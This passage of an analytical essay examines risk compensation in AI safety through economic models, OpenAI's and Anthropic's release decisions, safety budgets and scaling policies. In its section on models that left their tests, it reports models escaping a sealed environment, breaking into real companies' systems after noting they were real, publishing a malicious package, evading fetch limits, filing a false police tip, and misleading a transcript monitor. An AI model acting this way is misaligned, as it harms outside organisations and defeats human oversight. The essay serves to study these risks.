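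In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. Both states' behaviour depends on how dangerous the strongest version is. Solving the model with their settings, for a race in which one state starts ahead, gives:

| Risk per attempt with the strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
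| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version now, and both use the strongest if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the strongest version they can from the start | 17% |
| 6% | Both use the strongest version they can from the start | 6% |

Cutting the strongest version's risk from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the chance of disaster. Even a cut to 6% leaves the race more dangerous than it was when that version was too risky for anyone to use. A safety gain raises total risk when it leads a competitor to use a more dangerous version, or to act sooner, but is too small to offset that change.

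The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real technology, but the role of enmity is informative. When enmity makes losing very bad for a state, it is willing to use the strongest version of a technology even if that version is quite dangerous. It then has less restraint to give up when the technology becomes safer, so safety gains are more likely to lower total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". The draft suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce risk substantially, or work on the safety of a less powerful version instead.

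Reducing enmity between competitors never raises the lowest disaster risk they can achieve. Competitors who care less about losing have less reason to take risks, however safe the technology is.

Total risk can also rise in a race without any change in the methods available for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Developers divide it between safety and performance, and a higher-performing system may be harder to make safe. The outcome depends on three quantities:

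- *α*, the percentage gain in safety from 1% more computing spent on safety
- *β*, the percentage gain in performance from 1% more computing spent on performance
- *θ*, the percentage loss of safety from 1% more performance

If the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 2. A developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2 to the power of (0.5 − 2 × 0.5), or 0.71. Odds of 9 to 1 become 6.4 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 14%, even though safety spending has doubled and its share of the budget is unchanged.

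Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, so the claims describe patterns in those solutions and are not proven. They also found that a developer with a large enough cost advantage can both win and be very safe. A small advantage may instead lead its rivals to reduce safety.

### When safety gains last

Some safety research, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, shows the developer how much risk it is taking without directly making any system safer. Suppose, in Trammell's model with *k* = 1, that a developer believes *S* is 4 when it is really 2. It sets *C* at 3, and the true chance of survival is 22%. If tests show that *S* is 2, the developer cuts *C* to 1 and the chance rises to 61%.

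Tests can also reassure a developer, which can increase risk. If *S* is really 4 but the developer believes it is 2, learning the truth leads it to raise *C* from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 78% to 47%. Testing is therefore most valuable where developers are overconfident. In a race, the competitor that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead, so tests whose results everyone accepts could be particularly useful.

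Compensation also disappears if safety concerns aren't restraining developers, because a company that already builds and releases everything it can is unable to do more when safety improves. Oddly, this means safety research may do the most reliable good when the least careful developers use it. When he wrote his post, Trammell thought that safety concerns were not holding AI capabilities far below the level companies would otherwise choose, but that this could well change as the systems became more powerful. Some developers now withhold models or restrict access to them, so there is more room for compensation than before.

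A model of economic growth that Trammell built with Leopold Aschenbrenner is much more optimistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take technological progress as given and ask how much a society would sacrifice for safety. Their hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per period, is:

**hazard rate = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β***

*A* is the level of technology, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, so actual consumption is *A* × *x*. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up some consumption lowers it. The model requires *β* to be greater than both *α* and 1. (These exponents are unrelated to the *α* and *β* in the model of computing prices.)

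With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and society consumes all it can (*x* = 1). If society instead consumes 60% of what it can (*x* = 0.6), the hazard falls 28% below its level before technology doubled, and consumption still rises by 20%.

How much a society chooses to spend on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Richer people gain less from another purchase and have more to lose if the world ends, so they are willing to pay more for safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a luxury. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich, as pollution does in some accounts of economic development.

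Faster progress can then lower total risk by shortening the dangerous period. A hazard of 0.1% a year for 100 years adds up to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Passing through the same stages in 50 years cuts that to 4.9%. This applies to risks that come from having a technology. If the danger comes from each new step, such as training a more powerful model for the first time, taking the steps faster doesn't make them safer, and the effect on total risk is ambiguous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

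The model's obvious weakness is that a single planner makes the decisions. In an online discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that countries may pursue dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) limits this kind of model to an economy where humans are still in charge. These limitations are serious for AI, because several companies and countries are competing and one of the risks is that humans lose control.

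Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly argues that capabilities research can make a reasonable developer in a hurry willing to give up more for safety. Like the growth model, this argument depends on diminishing returns. So does the recovery in Trammell's one-developer model, where safety gains last once extra capability would bring little further benefit. The models therefore differ less over safety than over how much developers still stand to gain from more capability. AI developers expect to gain a great deal, which favours the more pessimistic models.

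### Telling the models apart

The models make different predictions about what follows a safety gain:

| Model | What to expect |
|---|---|
| A restrained developer | It expands the uses that the safeguard covers, and other uses much less |
| Close competition | Rivals expand too, including those without the safeguard |
| No restraint | Releases and use grow as they would have anyway, so total harm falls in line with the rate |
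| Safety as a luxury | As developers or societies get richer, they give up a growing share of the benefits of AI for safety |

Growth in use after a safety gain does not establish compensation, because use of AI was growing anyway. A better test would use a safeguard that reaches some users before others for reasons unrelated to demand. Suppose a classifier works in English a year before it works in Spanish. If the developer opens a risky feature to English speakers and keeps it closed to Spanish speakers, the safeguard probably caused the difference. If the classifier halves harm per use and English use then grows 20% more than Spanish use, total harm in English is 40% lower than it would have been without the classifier, instead of 50% lower, so compensation has offset a fifth of the gain.

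The comparison would have to run long enough to include slow responses. Researchers would also have to check that the safeguard did not itself make the product more useful. Records of release decisions would help with this. If a company wrote down that it was delaying a product because of a specific danger, and released it soon after fixing that danger, improved usefulness is a less likely explanation for the release.

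Bad news about safety is another test of the models. When a system turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a restrained developer should pull back, while one with no restraint would carry on. Waymo's pause in freeway rides in May 2026 fits the model with restraint, though the company may also have been trying to avoid trouble with regulators.

Researchers could test whether safety is a luxury by tracking the share of computing power or revenue that developers give up for it. A growing safety team is weak evidence if the rest of the company grows faster. Even a rising share would not prove that total risk was falling because, as Gan points out, nobody has yet measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

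## Three decisions about release and restriction

If a developer holds a product back because of a danger and releases it once a safeguard is ready, how much risk it takes depends on the safeguard. We can roughly check three decisions for this pattern because the companies explained them publicly. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic kept one powerful model from the public and then released another with extra safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet. For each, we can ask how exposure changed, what reason the company gave, and what it would probably have done without the safeguard.

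### Relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions

Sam Altman explained the change in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company could safely relax the restrictions in most cases now that it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports that he promised that within weeks people would be able to make ChatGPT respond in a more human way or act like a friend, and that around December adults who had verified their age would be able to ask for erotica.

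Taken at face value, this is an unusually open statement of risk compensation. OpenAI had imposed the restrictions because of a danger and would lift them because the danger had shrunk, which implies that it would otherwise have kept them. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to lift them. Axios notes that the move could help sell subscriptions and that Elon Musk's Grok already offered companions designed for sexual role-play. A company under that pressure might have relaxed its rules without any progress on safety, and it would still have had an incentive to attribute the change to progress.

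The safety gain also doesn't match the new uses well. OpenAI's measurements, published two weeks later, mostly concern people in a mental health crisis. The most relevant is the 80% fall in bad responses involving emotional reliance, which would offset a fivefold increase in such conversations. But OpenAI measured this while ChatGPT still refused to write erotica, so it shows little about how the chatbot would handle users who treat it as a sexual partner. It also doesn't measure whether children would get past the age check.

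In early September 2026, nine months after the planned launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed it several times and no longer had a date for it. The existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotic content. OpenAI had made the plan conditional on being able to check ages and keep minors out, so unfinished age checks may have delayed an expansion that another safeguard was supposed to permit.

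OpenAI has tightened its restrictions for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version without romantic language or implied feelings. The same age detection could later help OpenAI open the adult mode, and its errors would then matter more. Suppose 50 million users are under 18 and the system mistakes 5% of them for adults. Those 2.5 million teenagers now miss the extra protections. If the adult mode relied on the same system, they could also get erotica, even though the error rate would be unchanged.

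Altman's post is therefore fair evidence of what OpenAI was willing to do in October 2025, but the adult mode had not added to total risk by September 2026. The friendlier personality could increase exposure by making people talk to ChatGPT longer or confide in it more, but that effect is harder to judge. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period, and the totals don't show how many people came or stayed longer because of its personality.

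### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partner organisations because the model was so good at hacking. About two months later, the company increased exposure by releasing Claude Fable 5 to anyone with an account.

Fable 5 has classifiers that screen in real time for prohibited work such as developing malware. When they flag a risky cybersecurity request, a weaker model answers it instead.

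When a weaker model answers flagged requests, a false alarm gives an honest user a worse answer instead of none, so the developer can flag more requests than it could if it refused them. If the weaker model is already public, attackers whose requests are flagged get only what they could have had anyway.

Suppose attackers make 100 dangerous requests that Fable 5 could fulfil, and the weaker model could fulfil 20 of them. If the classifiers catch 95%, Fable 5 fulfils the other five and the weaker model fulfils 19 of the 95 that were caught, which makes 24 successes. Without the classifiers, all 100 would have succeeded, so the classifiers prevent about three-quarters of the harm. But if Anthropic had never released Fable 5 and the attackers had used the weaker model for everything, only 20 would have succeeded, so releasing Fable 5 with classifiers adds four successes.

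Whether the classifiers raised or lowered total risk depends on which of those alternatives would have happened without them. If Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 from the public, the classifiers permitted wider exposure. If competition would have forced Anthropic to release a model of this strength anyway, they replaced an unprotected release with a protected one.

The truth could lie in between, with Anthropic holding out for a while and then giving in. In the example, let *f* be the share of the year in which an unprotected Fable 5 would have been public. The number of successes per 100 requests, averaged over the year, would have been:

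**20 + 80 × *f***

This equals 24 when *f* is 5%, which is about 18 days. If competition would have forced an unprotected release for longer than that, the classifiers lowered total risk. The break-even share is the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss, no matter how good the weaker model is.

Persistent attackers make the condition harder to meet. If each attacker tries up to ten wordings of a request, and each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifiers, 40% of them reach Fable 5. The unprotected model would then have to be public for almost five months of the year before the classifiers lowered the total. The example also assumes that attackers make the same number of requests either way.

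Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 supports the first reading. Mythos 5 shares a system card with Fable 5 but runs without the cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still describing Mythos 5's users as partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic was therefore offering a model with these safeguards to everyone and one without them to only a few users. In April, it had also resisted competitive pressure by not publicly releasing a model that would have sold well. Both facts suggest that without classifiers, Anthropic would have held Fable 5 back for at least some months.

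The second reading becomes more plausible over a longer period. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that hacks as well as Fable 5, possibly within months, withholding Fable 5 would lose Anthropic customers and protect very few people. The classifiers probably brought forward a release that would have come anyway. If the alternative was a later release without classifiers, they would have added risk in the early months and reduced it afterward.

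*Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (B2B News, 2026) reports that within days of Fable 5's general release, US authorities ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it, citing national security, and that the company responded by disabling both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Customers had access to Fable 5 again no later than the end of August. During the shutdown, customers' exposure was zero regardless of how well the classifiers worked.

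### Models that left their tests

The classifiers on Fable 5 don't protect anyone while a developer is testing a model without them. Developers do this to find out what the underlying model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. If the network turns out to be connected to the internet, the model can end up attacking real systems.

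On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open.

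In the most damaging incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. It wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

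In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode.

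The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts don't establish that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions, because they also depend on how many runs each model had.

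The actions Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were milder but more varied. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

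The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip from an invented witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The harm was small, but Anthropic took more than two months to notice and report the incident.

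### Three very different rates

These disclosures come with denominators, which is rare, but the denominators lead to wildly different rates:

| Runs or transcripts examined | Number | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search in September | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
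| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The September figure is the least useful as a rate, although it looks the most reassuring. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of transcripts, including training runs, logs of subsidiary agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search is decent evidence that the transcripts contained no other incidents as serious. But a transcript in which the model had no connection, or no reason to attack anything, offered little opportunity for this kind of harm.

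Even the July figure probably understates the risk in a hacking test with an open internet connection. It covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not just those in which the connection was open and Claude was struggling to reach its target. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs were like that, six incidents would be a rate of 0.6%.

AISI's rate is the closest measure of what happens when a capable model without cyber safeguards has a hacking task and a live connection. It is based on 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It also counts any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, whereas Anthropic's seven runs all involved unauthorised access to real systems. None of the rates applies to ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and people don't ask Claude to break into things.

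Anthropic presented the milder actions it reported in October as examples, so we can't calculate a rate for them. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would also require the number of runs in which OpenAI's models had a chance to escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) does find one similarity, that both companies' models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

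### Why cutting the connection works differently

In August, Anthropic turned off internet access by default for cybersecurity tests. In October, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Turning off the internet connection, like barring Waymo from freeways, reduces exposure rather than the failure rate. Anthropic found that in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If those rates held on the real internet, running about 2.7 times as many tests would cancel the improvement. Without a connection, a model can't harm outside websites, no matter how many tests developers run or how it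 behaves.

That is true only if models can't escape the test environment. OpenAI's models got out of one that was supposed to be sealed, so exposure may be small but not zero for the most capable models. Anthropic has moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and has models try to break out of it so that staff can fix the weaknesses.

The suspension also applies only to evaluations. Several of the October incidents may have come from internal use, which the report also covers, and customers' agents still browse the web. Tests without internet access are also less realistic, as Anthropic acknowledged in July when it called for a debate about how to weigh realism against risk. An offline test might not reveal a tendency to send false tips through web forms. If that tendency first shows up in a released product, the suspension will have moved the risk from a few thousand tests to millions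 of users. Recorded or simulated websites would reduce this problem, though models may behave differently if they recognise the simulation.

The counterfactual here is fairly clear. Without the suspension, Anthropic would presumably have kept testing models on live websites, so this is a case of substitution, at least for now.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that internet access has resumed. It probably will resume, given that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and had restarted them by August 31, with a new classifier that checks for escape attempts, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

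Once the connection is back, total risk will depend on the monitors and on how many tests Anthropic runs. Early results for the monitors are mixed. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the summer's incidents, and that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

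### What three cases can't establish

The three decisions don't point to a single rule about how developers respond to safety gains:

| Decision | Change in exposure | Reason given | Likely course without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions | None from erotica by September 2026; unknown for the friendlier personality | OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems | Restrictions stay, unless competition wears them down |
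| Releasing Fable 5 | Large increase | Classifiers handle risky cyber requests | No general release for some months, then uncertain |
| Suspending internet access | Large decrease, for internal evaluations only | Monitoring had not been shown to catch the behaviour | Tests on live websites continue |

The three decisions differ in how much revenue the company gives up. Taking tests offline makes them less informative, but customers lose nothing. Keeping Fable 5 from the public would have cost Anthropic revenue every month, and OpenAI gives up some subscriptions by refusing to write erotica. We expect companies to reduce exposure more readily when they lose little revenue by doing so, so a suspended test is weak evidence that a company would suspend a profitable product. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have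 slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither is stopping. The delays to the adult mode are a partial counterexample, although OpenAI may have delayed it for legal or reputational reasons that have little to do with total harm.

The sample is also small and far from random. These decisions are well known because the companies announced them and because they obviously involve safety. Outsiders may never hear about a developer that gives an agent more access after good test results, which would be risk compensation, or one that drops a product because nobody could make it safe, which would be restraint. Both companies are also among those that publish the most about safety, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to developers that disclose less.

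Even three decisions chosen at random would be weak evidence of how often safeguards lead to wider exposure. If safeguards did so in only 30% of all such decisions, a random sample of three would still include two or more of those cases about 22% of the time.

The companies' stated reasons are also weak evidence. A developer would say "It is now safe enough" whether safety had really been holding it back or it had wanted to release the product all along. Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is more informative because the company stated it in advance, but the condition doesn't specify how often the monitors must catch a bad action to count as reliable.

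## Safety budgets and the conditions for stopping

A company's budget and any written conditions for stopping that it set in advance should be better evidence of whether safety work is replacing risky work than the reasons it gives for a release. If safety work were replacing risky work, the company would move resources from risky work to safety work, and it would sometimes delay a release because its conditions for stopping had been met.

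### What developers disclose about safety spending

The most useful public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power, or compute, it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track how developers allocate compute. Because the estimate covers only one week, we can't tell whether safety's share is rising.

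The growth of everything else is much better documented:

| | Earlier | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (Q3 2025) | $17.0 billion (Q3 2026) | 12-fold in a year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | $433 million (all of 2023) | nearly $10 billion (Q3 2026 alone) | about 4-fold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | – | – | about 3-fold a year |
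| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute | unknown | 6% (one week in July 2026) | unknown |

The revenue figures come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The compute figures come from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI.

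If half of Anthropic's compute goes to research and the rest to customers, safety work would use about $300 million of compute a quarter. That is $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times what the company spent on all its compute in 2023. The rest of its research would use $4.7 billion a quarter, almost 16 times as much as safety work. Safety work can therefore grow a great deal and still be much smaller than other research.

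Even less is known about safety staff. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, included a survey question on how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their sizes. The index found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

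Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its yearly safety spending in dollars. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, but that money also covers health research. For comparison, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

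Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have shrunk as a share of the company's total, because the promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total three years later.

The compute needed for monitoring, by contrast, grows with use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes checks that OpenAI introduced after pausing some of its frontier training. With a fixed amount of compute, a 20% overhead would reduce the monitored work by about 17%. But if compute triples each year, the added compute makes up for that in two months. The monitoring may still lower total risk by catching failures, but it would not limit the amount of activity for long.

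### Why a bigger share would not show substitution

A developer could double safety's share of its compute from 5% to 10% while its total compute quadruples. If it started with 100 units, safety work would grow eightfold, from 5 units to 40, but the rest of its work would still grow almost fourfold, from 95 to 360.

Testing for substitution again means asking what the developer would have done without the extra safety work. It might have trained a more powerful model sooner, served more customers or left the money unspent. These alternatives have different effects on risk, but the share of the budget spent on safety doesn't show which one would have happened.

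The label "safety" also covers very different work. A filter that makes a chatbot acceptable to schools may bring in millions of new users, while a test that reveals a dangerous ability may delay a release. Both could count towards the same 6%. A company that wants a better ratio can relabel some of its reliability research as safety.

On the other hand, safety work doesn't have to displace anything to reduce total risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the dangerous period. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

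In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. In the model, then, safety work that grows alongside risky research could greatly reduce the risk without slowing that research, but the figures depend on an assumption about how much safety research helps.

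Compute is scarce enough for these choices to matter. Anthropic attributes much of its third-quarter operating loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its long contracts. A company in that position gives up customers or research whenever it assigns more compute to safety. Outsiders would learn more if it published which of the two it gave up than if it published the share of compute assigned to safety.

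### What the written conditions limit

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

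Under this limit, a model's capability therefore determined when Anthropic had to act, and the company could continue only if its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's stated aim was to limit the absolute risk from its own models, whatever other developers did, but it never gave a number for acceptable risk.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

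- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

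Neither promise covers a race against a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation that worries people most. The requirement for evidence about every competitor is also hard to meet. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

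A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more compute together ordinarily amount to a ninefold scale-up in a year. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold scale-up.

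In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures actual acceleration, however much AI contributes. If progress would have slowed to a threefold scale-up without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold, half of the year's progress (on the logarithmic scale that Anthropic's example implies) would come from AI without meeting the test. A threshold for the pace of progress is also a poor substitute for a limit on risk, because a company can run a dangerous system while progress is steady.

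According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The two promises to delay would then apply, and any risk report with important parts removed would need an outside review, but no work would automatically stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In a discussion of the piece on another forum, one commenter argues that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to say that the delay depended on rivals.

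OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to capability. The April 2025 version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Before release, a model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI may relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That judgement concerns total risk, but OpenAI makes it alone and sets no numerical limit.

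Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing a model that has reached one, DeepMind reviews the case that its safeguards are good enough. If a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help, according to a paragraph the company quoted in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. This is much weaker than a promise to stop.

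| Framework | What triggers action | What must be good enough | How rivals matter | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before version 3 | Capability | Safeguards | Could justify revising the policy | "Acceptable" risk from its own models, with no number |
| Anthropic since version 3 | Capability | The argument that risk is contained | Determine whether Anthropic has promised to delay | None |
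| OpenAI | Capability | Safeguards | Can justify weaker requirements | None with a number |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | Safeguards | May affect whether it follows its own protocols | None |

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". They also want OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group, and say it is unclear who at DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

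Zvi expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing it. If he is right, the frameworks describe how developers generally think about danger but are not a reliable guide to when they will stop. He argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because otherwise they will find reasons not to when it matters.

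### How small additions become a large total

Version 3 has a procedure for arguments based on marginal risk. It applies if Anthropic decides that the industry's total risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The company must then publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how they affected its decision and describe its efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps govern Anthropic must both approve the report. These disclosure requirements are useful, but they don't limit how much risk the company may add or how high the industry's total may go.

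Suppose that five developers each release four models a year, and that regulators accept any model with at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe. Every release just meets the limit. After three years there are 60 models, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is:

**1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%**

No single release broke the rule, but the total is 58 times the limit for one model. (This assumes that the models' risks are independent.)

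Suppose attackers would carry out one serious attack a year without advanced AI, and ten a year if they could misuse at least one of five equally helpful models. If one of the five developers withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and there would still be ten attacks. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together cause nine extra attacks a year.

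Each developer in this example judges its own model correctly, but judging the models separately doesn't establish whether the combined risk from all five is acceptable. Only a limit that applies to all five developers would prevent the nine attacks.

### Would it help if one developer stopped?

Developers' main argument against stopping alone also rests on this. Anthropic writes in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation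 "has not yet arisen".

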